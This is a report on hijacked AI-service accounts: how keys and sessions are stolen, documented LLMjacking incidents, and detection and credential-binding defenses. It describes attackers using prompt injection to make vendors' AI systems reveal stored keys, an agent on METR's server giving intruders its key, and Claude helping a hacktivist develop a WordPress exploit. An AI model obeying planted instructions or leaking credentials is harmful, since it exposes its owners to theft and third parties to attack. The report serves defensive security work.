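# Detecting misuse of AI services run through hijacked legitimate accounts

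## How AI accounts are hijacked and why a clean history hides the intruder

Account takeover is the use of a customer's account without the customer's permission. Banks, shops and email services have dealt with it for years. Companies that sell access to AI models now have the same problem, because a thief can run up very large bills on somebody else's account and the models are useful for breaking into other systems.

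The provider is the company that runs the AI service and sees its traffic, which includes a cloud platform that hosts other companies' models. A customer's account with the provider is an organization, which may hold many users, keys and applications. The owner is the account's legitimate holder, and the intruder is anyone who uses the account without the owner's permission. A credential is anything the provider accepts as proof of the right to use the account, such as a password. Much of the difficulty in detecting intruders is that a credential doesn't show who is using it.

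### What the provider can tell from one request

A user logs in to a chat application, often with a password and a second check such as a code on a phone. The provider's server then gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. According to Okta, a company that sells login software, the token is usually a string that the server looks up in its own records. Some services instead use a JSON web token, which contains the user's permissions and a cryptographic signature, so a server can check it without looking anything up. A thief with a working copy of either kind of token doesn't need the password or the second check.

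Programs mostly access AI services with an API key, a long secret string sent with every request. *Authentication*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes keys that act as a particular user from keys that act as a service account, a named identity for a piece of software. An older type belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the organization, and isn't tied to a user or service account. Whoever creates a key chooses when it expires. The presets range from 3 hours to 30 days, and "Never" is also available unless the organization has set a maximum lifetime.

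Providers also issue short-lived access tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access without handling anyone's password. Under Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a customer's program obtains a signed statement of its identity from a system the customer already uses, such as a cloud platform, and sends it to Anthropic. Anthropic checks the signature, compares the details with a rule the customer wrote, and returns an access token for one service account. The token lasts an hour by default, and the customer can set anything from 60 seconds to 24 hours. OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, a coding agent (an AI model that carries out programming tasks over many steps), where tokens last at most an hour.

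OAuth tokens aren't always short-lived, though. Anthropic's *Authentication* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a command that creates a one-year OAuth token for scripts that run where nobody can log in through a browser.

All of these are bearer credentials unless the provider ties them to a particular device or network. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defined a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways. The holder doesn't have to prove anything else, as with cash and most concert tickets.

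Suppose a small accounting firm has a program that summarizes invoices through Anthropic's API. One request looks roughly like this:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer [the firm's API key]
anthropic-version: 2026-10-21

model: claude-opus-5-5
max_tokens: 1024
messages: [instructions and the text of one invoice]
```

The provider uses the key to look up the organization and, with the newer key types, the user or service account. The connection supplies an IP address, and the client software usually sends its name and version. The provider also has the time, the model used, the full text of the task and the number of tokens it consumed (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill). According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the response includes a request ID and the organization's ID so that both sides can find the exchange in their logs. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes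 nearly the same scheme, with extra headers for customers who need to specify which organization and project the usage counts against.

Nothing in the request shows who sent it. If a thief copies the key off the firm's server and sends an identical request from a rented machine, the provider's lookup returns the same firm, in the same good standing. The IP address will probably differ, but the firm's own address also changes when it moves to another data center or an employee tests the program from a hotel. The provider also can't see how many copies of the key exist or, if the firm sells its program to clients, which client supplied the text.

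### How the credentials get out

Infostealers are malware that copies login data from an infected computer and sends it to the operator. In an example from Okta, someone in Israel downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and the infostealer inside it took session data for OpenAI and ChatGPT from Chrome. Operators sell the stolen data as "logs", with a folder for each machine, and buyers use software to pick out the sessions for AI services. Newer infostealers also search for strings that look like Anthropic or OpenAI keys and for the configuration files of AI tools. Those files aren't hard to find. Claude Code, for example, keeps its login in a file at a documented location on Linux and Windows, though on a Mac it normally uses the encrypted Keychain.

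Many thefts need no malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes customers who leave keys and session tokens in public code on GitHub, in the install files of mobile apps, in Docker containers (software packaged with everything it needs to run), on websites and in chatbots. It identifies such exposure as the most common source of the compromised access that fraudulent resellers use. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets. *Token Jacking*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports cases in which attackers were using exposed credentials in a resale service within minutes.

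Unit 42 also describes poisoned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installs one, it steals the credentials in their environment. It then infects whatever code they release next, so the theft spreads to people who never installed the original package.

A customer who guards a key well can still lose it through a supplier. Anthropic describes intruders who stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors. Others used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will process, to make vendors' own AI systems reveal the keys they held. Anthropic says that two such groups took the keys from customers' environments and that neither got into Anthropic's own systems. A provider in that position has no record of the theft, so unless someone else spots the leak, its first evidence is the use of the stolen keys.

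Replacing a stolen credential doesn't always keep the thief out. Anthropic found criminals running websites that offered discounted access to AI models. The download posed as Claude Code or a similar tool but collected every credential on the machine. When a victim's account was reset, the program captured the new session and sent them that too. Unit 42 warns that a thief who gets a developer's privileged login, rather than a single key, can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logging.

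### What one malware dump contained

On August 2, 2026, a batch of infostealer logs appeared for free on Telegram, a messaging service, and Okta searched it for AI credentials. The batch covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 distinct Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines (about 7%), and 164 of those tokens had not yet expired. It also found 24 API keys that still worked, all for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two smaller services, Groq and OpenRouter. In a separate count, Okta found 2,937 encrypted web tokens related to logins, most of them OpenAI's. A thief can't read these tokens but may be able to replay them.

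These numbers are a weak measure of the whole problem. Dark-web sellers give away some logs to advertise their paid subscriptions, and the paid logs may or may not be fresher or richer in AI accounts. An unexpired token may also be unusable. As Okta points out, the victim's employer may have spotted the leak and locked the account, or may accept connections only from a known range of IP addresses. So 164 is closer to an upper limit on the Anthropic sessions in that count that a thief could have opened than to an estimate of them. The count of 24 keys probably understates key theft, since many keys are stored on servers and in code, and this kind of malware mostly steals data from browsers.

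Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That seems to depend on Google logins, which were found on 4,144 of the machines and give access to email and many other services as well as Gemini. More importantly, the figure is a share of infected machines, so a provider can't use it to work out what share of its customers have hijacked accounts.

### Takeover and its lookalikes

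*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) divides the trade into two schemes, fake sign-ups and account takeover. In a fake sign-up scheme, operators register accounts in bulk under invented identities to collect free trials and promotional credits, then resell the access. Kirk's team logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts against one AI video company in a month, from 251 IP addresses. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that this gray market sells access at 70% to 90% below subscription prices.

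A fake account is fraudulent from the start, so the provider has a fair chance of catching it at signup, when the same few addresses recur and the email domains are disposable. A hijacked account belongs to a real customer who honestly passed every check before someone else got hold of the credential.

Insiders are harder to classify. An employee who uses the company's key for a private business has permission to use the account but exceeds it, often from the expected laptop and network. Customers who resell their own access can produce traffic that looks exactly like that of a stolen key in a resale service, because in both cases many unrelated people send requests through one account. Notifying the account holder of suspicious activity is the obvious response to a theft, but when the account holder is the reseller, it tips off the culprit. A provider that confuses resellers with theft victims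 will also end up banning victims.

A person can be both a reseller's willing customer and a victim of account takeover. Anthropic describes a group that sold "cheap Claude access", a purchase of doubtful legality, but passed the buyers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

### Why good standing helps the intruder

According to Anthropic, stolen AI credentials give an intruder loot, compute and cover. Loot is the resale value of the keys and accounts, which have established markets. Compute means the intruder's own work, including attacks on other targets, runs at the owner's expense. Cover means the activity appears in the provider's records as the owner's. Kirk says investigators find it far harder to trace an attack to its source when it was run through a stolen AI account.

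A hijacked account hides an intruder well because the usual checks all concern the account's owner. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask a person for a physical government ID and perhaps a selfie, or a business for registration and tax details, before it opens certain models and features. This is a serious check that makes fake accounts harder to create, but the approval attaches to the account or organization. Later requests carry a key but no proof of who sent them, so a thief who holds the key can use whatever the approval opened to it.

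Payment history is worse because it increases what an intruder can do. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organization that has bought $5 of credit in total may use up to $500 a month. This monthly usage limit rises automatically to $5,000 after $100 in purchases and to $200,000 after $500. An intruder with the key of a firm that has spent $500 in total can therefore inherit a monthly limit 400 times that amount. OpenAI sets its rate limits for the organization and the project, not for each user.

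An account owner can set a hard spending limit that stops requests, but a spending alert lets them continue. Unit 42 notes that many providers bill in cycles, so the victim may not learn of the theft until the intruder has used an enormous amount of the service. In some of Unit 42's cases, the charges came to nearly a million dollars.

Account age has the same flaw. Three years of invoice summaries are good evidence that the accounting firm is honest, but almost no evidence that the firm is the one sending requests tonight. A provider worried about fake accounts may naturally relax its scrutiny of old ones, but if it does, it also relaxes its scrutiny of an intruder using an old account.

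Because takeover is rare, old accounts may well be safer than new ones on average, which is a reason to keep the sign-up checks. But that average doesn't help with the old accounts that intruders are using. A hijacked account's history is valuable as a record of how the owner normally behaves, but it is nearly worthless as evidence that the current user can be trusted. The provider also can't simply sort accounts into good and bad, because the owner usually keeps working while the intruder does. One hacktivist described by Anthropic rotated stolen keys so that the malicious requests would blend in with the owners' own.

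### How to count a detector's mistakes

Any method of detecting hijacked accounts will miss some and flag some that haven't been hijacked. The counts below are made up and assume a provider with 100,000 accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hijacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are hijacked, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of hijacked accounts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-hijacked accounts that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are hijacked, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. A provider can calculate the same four numbers for sessions instead of accounts, which makes more sense when the owner and an intruder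 use the same account at the same time.

If 1 in 1,000 accounts is hijacked, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about twelve innocent customers for every hijacked account it finds, because legitimate accounts outnumber hijacked ones 999 to 1.

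## Recorded cases of hijacked AI accounts

Most public evidence about hijacked AI accounts comes from individual cases. Security firms describe break-ins that clients paid them to clean up, providers describe accounts they banned, and occasionally a victim explains what went wrong. A complete report covers how the intruder got access, what they did with it, how long the intrusion lasted and what signs revealed them. Those signs are the most useful detail for anyone building a detector, but they are also what companies most often leave out.

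### The cases of 2024

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to access someone else's language models. Sysdig reports that in the first documented cases, from mid-2024, intruders took cloud credentials from systems they had broken into and then checked which AI services they could access with them.

Attackers at first used models that the victim had already enabled. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, they later began enabling other models themselves, so a cloud customer could become a victim without ever having used AI. Sysdig's data for July 11, 2024 include more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Some attacks could cost a victim over $100,000 a day if the intruder chose an expensive model such as Claude 3 Opus.

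Microsoft sued a similar group in December 2024 and later named it Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group had collected API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and built software that let others generate forbidden images with them, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft noticed in July 2024 that customers' keys were being used to generate content against its rules, and only then worked out that the keys had been stolen.

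### Bills that grew in hours

In February 2026, an intruder with the Google Cloud key of a small development company in Mexico ran up a bill of $82,314.44 using Gemini's text and image models. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI. The developers said the charges built up in roughly two days (Tech Newsday, *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*, 2026), which would make the daily spending nearly 7,000 times the usual amount. An increase that large should be very easy to detect, but the bill still reached that total.

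Larger companies have also had AI accounts hijacked. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled multiple cases in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transportation companies, and the findings appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Individual incidents cost more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total reached up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access, according to the Google figures quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

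*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) summarizes several ways the intruders got in. One was through a badly configured key for a service account on a cloud machine. Another was through a fake application portal that asked the victim to paste in text containing a live access token. Other intruders took keys from public code on GitHub or used a stolen GitHub token to get into private code.

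Intruders who harvested keys in bulk first tested them with requests that limited the model's answer to a single token. Such a request costs almost nothing, so it doesn't set off a spending alert. Duggan recommends searching logs for runs of these requests. A single request is weak evidence, since a developer might send one to check that a new key works. It is more suspicious when the key has worked for months and the request comes from an unfamiliar address.

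In several of these incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services that the intruders used. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) also describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged. A provider can spot a newly activated service without knowing anything about the customer's normal use. Companies activate AI services for the first time every day, however, so activation is a much stronger warning sign if heavy use starts within minutes.

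In the fastest recorded case, a resale proxy called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. A resale proxy forwards its customers' requests to an AI provider through a pool of other people's credentials. Jet Night's call count was about six times the number in Sysdig's data for a whole day in July 2024. Its customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use. The victim got nearly $1 million in charges, though it isn't clear that all of them came from the same eight hours.

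None of these three accounts of Google's findings explains who noticed the intrusions or how. Duggan also points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, so the figures describe large cases that Google chose to show and can't be treated as averages.

Unit 42's cases of exposed credentials, where charges reached nearly $1 million, look similar. In some of them, Unit 42 linked huge numbers of malicious requests to internet domains running new-api, a free program for operating a resale proxy. It doesn't say how long any case lasted or how it was discovered. Unit 42 estimates that resale services can generate tens of millions of calls a day, and Jet Night's eight hours of activity would be small by comparison.

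### Who noticed first

In late August 2026, Anthropic began telling some Claude users that intruders had been using their accounts. The intruders got in with login sessions copied by infostealer malware. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) lists five families of this malware on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. None of it targeted Claude in particular, but Anthropic told users that someone had apparently started picking the Claude sessions out of a much larger collection of stolen data and using up the owners' paid allowances.

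Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in Britain, noticed that his usage kept climbing when he wasn't using Claude. He stopped the services he was running, but his usage still rose from 45% to 55% of his limit, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026). He contacted Anthropic, which told him that someone had used a stolen browser login session to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code, a coding agent. Another subscriber reported reaching 49% of their limit in about 12 minutes.

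De Swardt's test worked because he knew his own programs were off, so any increase in usage had to come from somewhere else. Anthropic didn't know that, and could see only that a consultant with a history of heavy use was still using Claude heavily.

Anthropic's systems detected some of this activity, according to its notice to affected users. The company signed them out and refunded charges it judged unauthorized. There is no public information on how long the intruders had been using the accounts by then. Anthropic warned that the malware may have been on a user's computer "for some time", but that doesn't show how long the account was misused, since a thief can hold a stolen session for a while before using or selling it. De Swardt claimed that his machine hadn't been compromised, so the explanation for his case rests on Anthropic's investigation.

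Account owners also seem to have noticed quickly when attackers broke into OpenCode, a coding agent that can use several companies' models. Some customers store their AI keys on its online platform, OpenCode Console. On October 17, 2026, OpenCode announced that attackers had got into an older system overnight and affected 1.4% of Console users. Developers were soon posting about spending alerts and charges they didn't recognize, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026).

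OpenCode linked the theft to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. That would require an enormous number of answers, and so a lot of stolen usage. Skeptics replied that this was an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown what the intruders did with the answers. The dispute isn't very important for detection, because distillation and resale both produce a lot of traffic, but it matters more for judging the harm.

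The best public evidence that a provider can spot a theft before the victim does is a breach at Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications. Between October 24 and 26, 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive Comet account to enter some of the company's internal test workspaces. A flaw in the software's settings then exposed 29 of the keys that Comet uses for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet found out when an AI provider alerted it to unusual activity (Brinsa, 2026, *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*).

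Comet's developers added a matching fix to their public code on October 26, which suggests that the alert arrived within about two days of the break-in. Brinsa doesn't identify the provider, describe the unusual activity or report what the intruder did with the 29 keys, so it's impossible to tell which signal triggered the alert.

### A large bill that nobody noticed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had an API key stolen in March 2026. A researcher's personal server could be reached over the internet. It was protected by a Google login, but the login had a fail-open flaw that let in people it should have kept out. According to MSSP Alert's *AI safety organization METR reports API key theft and credit misuse*, the intruders probably found the server through public lists of security certificates issued to websites. They asked an AI agent on the server for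 its API key and got it. They also added their own login key so they could return.

Over three weeks, the intruders at METR used about $600,000 worth of model access, or nearly $29,000 a day. The Mexican company's intruder spent at a broadly similar rate, about $41,000 a day. That was absurdly high for the Mexican company, but METR's routine heavy use of models hid the theft there, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

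The stolen key drew on free credits with no spending cap, so METR wasn't paying for the extra use and had less reason to look at it. METR (2026) believes the intruders didn't get any sensitive information and calls the incident a near miss.

METR's case shows why a provider can't detect theft with a single spending threshold for all customers. A threshold of $30,000 a day would have flagged the intruder at the Mexican company but missed the one at METR. A threshold low enough to flag both would also flag customers with heavy legitimate use.

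### Attacks run on other people's keys

In the cases so far, the intruders mostly wanted model output to use or sell. Others wanted a model to help them attack somebody else. The best descriptions of this second group come from Anthropic, which can read the requests. Anthropic labels each group it tracks GTG (Generative Threat Group) plus a number.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that looked for API keys in public software containers and tested any it found. The campaign then ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist's traffic was mixed in with the key owners'.

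Claude helped the hacktivist develop an attack that created an administrator account on WordPress, the website software, without a valid login. The attack worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist's agents copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a dark web search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

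Anthropic doesn't say how much the misuse cost the owners of the keys. It may have been very little compared with a resale case, yet the political opinions of 140,000 people leaked. The amount an intruder spends on a stolen account is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do with it.

GTG-50014 covers several criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They obtained one target's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks. During that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

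One of them also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment card records. Building such a shop probably involves a lot of ordinary programming, such as a database, a web page and a map, so much of the traffic on that key could have looked like any developer's work.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had extorted hotel booking and financial technology companies, used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated testing system to get the vendor's keys for several AI providers. From then on, the actor's attack tools automatically used these keys instead of the actor's own in attacks on the vendor and unrelated targets.

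The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, using a method that had already worked once, adjusted slightly for each company. The goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed. The four days cover only this later campaign. Anthropic doesn't say how long the stolen keys stayed in use, so the case can't be compared directly with the month and the three weeks in the other two.

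Anthropic eventually found and disrupted all three operations but doesn't say what revealed any of them. It could have been the content of the requests, a complaint from a victim, a tip from another company or something about the traffic. The cases therefore don't prove that any particular detection method works.

People with less skill can now buy the tools for this kind of attack. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool advertised on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys into a panel, sets a budget cap and supplies a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but the security company Bitsight couldn't verify this. A buyer could use the budget cap to keep each stolen key's bill low enough that the owner doesn't notice.

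### Loud use and quiet use

The cases fall roughly into two types. In loud use, the intruder tries to get as much out of a credential as possible before someone disables it. This suits resellers, who can replace a disabled key with another from their pool. In quiet use, the intruder needs access for long enough to finish an operation, and so has a reason to stay close to the owner's normal activity.

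How loud hijacked use is depends on the owner as well as the intruder. METR's intruders spent $600,000 and stayed hidden, while De Swardt noticed a rise of ten percentage points on a personal subscription. An attack can also be loud if it runs many agents at once, and a reseller with enough keys can stay quiet on each one by spreading its traffic across them. The distinction between loud and quiet use is still useful because the two call for different detectors. A provider can find most loud use by counting requests and dollars, but to find quiet use it has to look at where requests come from and what they contain.

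The published cases include only operations that somebody detected, which distorts the recorded durations in particular. In Anthropic's cases, one operation lasted a month and another three weeks, but those that remain undetected may last much longer.

The way cases are found also skews the record. Incident response firms hear from customers whose bills have become alarming. Providers' investigators look for dangerous requests, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Someone who uses a stolen key to write an ordinary phone app at $10 a day wouldn't run up a bill large enough to bring in Mandiant or send requests that would interest a threat investigator. The published cases would look the same whether there were a great many such people or hardly any.

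The table lists the two types and the signals each is likely to leave. Some signals come directly from the cases, while others, such as the mixture of unrelated tasks, follow from how the intruders work.

| | Loud use for resale | Quiet use for an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest cases | Jet Night; Unit 42's cases | GTG-50029; the ShinyHunters affiliates |
| Published duration | Under eight hours for Jet Night's 500,000 calls; none given by Unit 42 | About three weeks to a month |
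| Signals in volume and cost | A sudden jump in requests and spending, often far beyond anything the owner has done before | Perhaps a small rise, easily lost in the owner's own use |
| Signals in the account | One-token test requests, newly activated AI services, service accounts that exist only briefly | A tested key that then goes on working normally for its owner |
| Signals in the connection | Large numbers of requests from servers that run proxy software | Requests from a network or program the owner doesn't use |
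| Signals in the work | Many unrelated tasks from many different people | A sustained project, such as scanning websites or writing attack code, that doesn't fit the owner's business |
| What can hide it | An owner with heavy normal use, as at METR | Low volume, and ordinary programming mixed in with the attack |

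## Checking whether a credential is known to be stolen or is used in the wrong place

The easiest checks to run don't require knowing how a customer behaves. A provider can search for its own keys in the places where thieves look for them, and it can refuse a credential used from a machine or network where it doesn't belong. Both checks give few false alarms. For example, a provider can look up a string found on a public website to confirm whether it is one of its live keys. It therefore makes sense to run these checks before any statistical ones, even though they only catch thefts where the credential turns up in one of these places.

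### Searching for leaked keys

Most AI keys have a recognizable format. Anthropic's start with `sk-ant-api`, and Google's older ones start with `AIza`. GitHub searches the public code it hosts for such patterns. Under an agreement announced in *Anthropic is now a GitHub secret scanning partner* (GitHub, 2024), GitHub forwards any exposed Anthropic key to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates the key and emails the user. The arrangement now covers five kinds of Anthropic credential, including session IDs, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*.

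For AI companies outside the partner program, GitHub alerts only the people who run the code project, and someone then has to read the alert and revoke the key. That seems to have been the arrangement for DeepSeek, Cohere and Google Gemini keys when GitHub (2025) added them to its scanner. Customers can automate the revocation. A tool described in GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* finds and deactivates a leaked Claude key, but it needs an administrator's key for the same organization, and a leak of that key would be much worse.

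A provider can search stolen-credential dumps in the same way, comparing the strings in them with its live keys and sessions. The free infostealer logs that Okta examined are easy to get, but logs that criminals sell privately are harder. By the time a seller gives a batch away, a buyer may already have used the best accounts in it.

A match shows that a key is exposed but doesn't show that an intruder has used it. The provider still has good reason to revoke the key at once, because proof of misuse would come only after an intruder had used it. Revoking the key also stops the owner's program from working, possibly in the middle of the night.

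Leak matching also depends on keys being meant to stay secret. Developers routinely put Google's keys for services such as Maps in public web pages, where they served only to identify a project. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 of these keys that had silently gained access to Gemini, which could happen when someone enabled Gemini in the same project. If Google had revoked every key it found on a public page, maps on many websites would have stopped working.

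Google's solution was a new type of Gemini key with built-in fast action against leaked keys. Gemini began rejecting unrestricted old keys on June 19, 2026, and Google planned to end support for all old keys by September. The change also caused problems for honest customers. In the forum thread *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a developer complained that the new keys failed with Google's own software library.

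### How many keys leak, and how long they work

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in code added to public GitHub projects in 2025, 81% more than the year before. But the count includes secrets for databases and other tools built around AI models, so only some of them would let a thief use a model.

GitGuardian finds about seven Claude keys per million commits (saved sets of changes). At that rate, the 1.94 billion public commits of 2025 would contain roughly 14,000 Claude keys, counting repeats.

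*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against treating a scanner's count of secrets as an exact total. The count depends on which patterns the scanner checks for and how it handles duplicates, and finding a secret doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone abused it.

Some researchers have tested whether the keys they found still worked. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched 10 million websites in September 2025, loading them as a browser would. For *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein looked for AI keys in files on VirusTotal, where people upload software to check it for malware. GitGuardian tested secrets of all kinds that it found in the settings files of AI tools.

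| Search | Found | Still working |
|---|---:|---:|
| GitGuardian, AI tool settings on GitHub | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 (9%) |
| Demir and colleagues, websites | 1,037 possible OpenAI keys | 181 (17%) |
| Fishbein, VirusTotal files | 647 AI keys | 3 (0.5%) |

Fishbein takes the near-total failure rate as a strong sign that AI providers scan VirusTotal and revoke the keys they find. That may be true, but many of the files were old, so their keys had plenty of time to expire or be replaced by their owners. The three live keys came from recent uploads, which fits either explanation.

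Leaked credentials in general stay valid much longer. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026. This can't be compared directly with Fishbein's 0.5%, because GitGuardian started with secrets known to work and Fishbein started with whatever was in the files. Still, it shows that keys can keep working for years when they aren't revoked automatically. GitGuardian says teams don't revoke them because they are afraid of breaking a running product.

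Demir and colleagues saw the same reluctance when they warned the affected websites. Within two weeks, the number of OpenAI keys visible on the sites fell from 153 to 44. But across the services they tested, the number of working credentials fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 still worked after nearly six months. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without disabling it, which doesn't help if a thief or a web archive already has a copy. If a provider finds an exposed key, it can revoke the key without first warning the owner.

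Thieves act on exposed credentials much faster than owners do. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers at the security company Entro deliberately exposed working Amazon cloud credentials, some with access to AI models, and recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came within minutes, so a provider that scans for exposed credentials once a day would often find them only after thieves had tried them.

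Scanning code hosts also misses keys that appear only once a site goes live. Of the credentials that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, 62% were in bundles, files that a build tool assembles for the live site. Nearly a quarter of the OpenAI keys were in scripts loaded from another company's server.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found that the secret scanner at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and small applications, missed many keys written into the applications' code. Another 138 applications recorded sensitive credentials that users had typed in, such as OpenAI keys, so users can lose a key without ever publishing it.

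### Making a copy useless

Credential binding ties a credential to a device, network or workload so that a copy fails elsewhere. This works even if nobody has found the leak, and the failed attempt can trigger an alert.

The simplest binding is a network allowlist, a list of the IP addresses from which a customer's requests may come. Under OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a request with a valid key from any other address fails with the error `ip_not_authorized`. The error goes to the sender, who may be a thief, but the provider also gets a record that a valid key was used from a forbidden address. Either someone has copied the key or the customer forgot to list one of its own addresses, such as a backup data center.

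The risk of forgetting an address is a big reason to leave allowlists off, since a company has to know every address its programs use. OpenAI allows only 50 entries, although one entry can cover a range. A wide range is easier to maintain but lets in more strangers, especially if it belongs to a cloud platform where the thief can also rent a machine.

OpenAI's API allowlist doesn't cover its developer website, where customers manage the list. An intruder with an administrator's stolen login could presumably turn the allowlist off.

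Anthropic also recommends allowlisting for API keys. In its Claude applications, however, the feature is available only on Enterprise plans, according to *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, so an individual subscriber like De Swardt couldn't have used it. ChatGPT workspaces have a similar control, but it is off by default. OpenAI says someone at an unlisted address can still sign in but can't load new data.

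Mutual TLS ties access to a cryptographic key instead of a network address. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, and proves that it owns the certificate by signing part of the opening exchange with a private key that it never sends.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes how a customer can require each request to carry an accepted certificate as well as the usual API key. The customer uploads the certificate of the authority that issues its machines' certificates, activates it for a project or the whole organization, and sends requests to a special OpenAI address. A thief who has only the API key gets the error `certificate_required`. This error is better evidence of theft than a strange IP address, since a machine keeps its certificate when it changes networks, but a misconfigured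 new server would cause the same error.

The protection fails if the private key is in an ordinary file next to the API key, because malware can copy both. OpenAI doesn't check certificate revocation lists, so the customer has to block the stolen certificate by changing its own settings.

Any OpenAI API organization can use mutual TLS, while xAI offers it to enterprise customers on request (*mTLS Authentication*). Small customers may not bother with it, because every machine needs a certificate, certificates expire, and a mistake cuts off the service.

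DPoP (Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession) protects OAuth tokens in a similar way. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public key when it requests a token. The server ties the token to a fingerprint of that key. For every request, the program uses its private key to sign a short statement of the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature, so the server rejects the request, and the failure shows that someone has the token without its key. A copy of an entire signed request is also of little use, because the statement soon expires and works for only one address.

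Okta recommends DPoP against token theft, but customers can use it only if their provider supports it. Anthropic's workload federation returns a plain bearer token. OpenAI's federation for machines with certificates doesn't use DPoP either, though OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* requires an accepted certificate alongside the token on every call. The token isn't tied to a particular certificate, so a thief could apparently use it with a certificate stolen from another of the customer's machines. OpenAI's certificate-based federation also doesn't work with Codex.

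For people who log in through a browser, the equivalent is Device-Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC. At login, the browser creates a private key, ideally inside a security chip that won't export it, and gives the website the matching public key. The site issues a session token that expires quickly, and the browser has to sign a fresh challenge with the private key to renew it. A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it, and the site can treat the failed renewal as a sign of theft.

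DBSC is aimed at infostealers, and it would have been useful against the theft of Claude sessions in August. Okta reports that Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support DBSC, but each website has to add support on its own servers. Okta doesn't name any AI provider that has done so. A provider that adopts DBSC will still have to accept ordinary sessions from browsers without it, at least for a while.

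Google's earlier attempt to protect browser data is a reason for caution. In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which encrypted sensitive data stored in Chrome, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

### Keys that expire quickly

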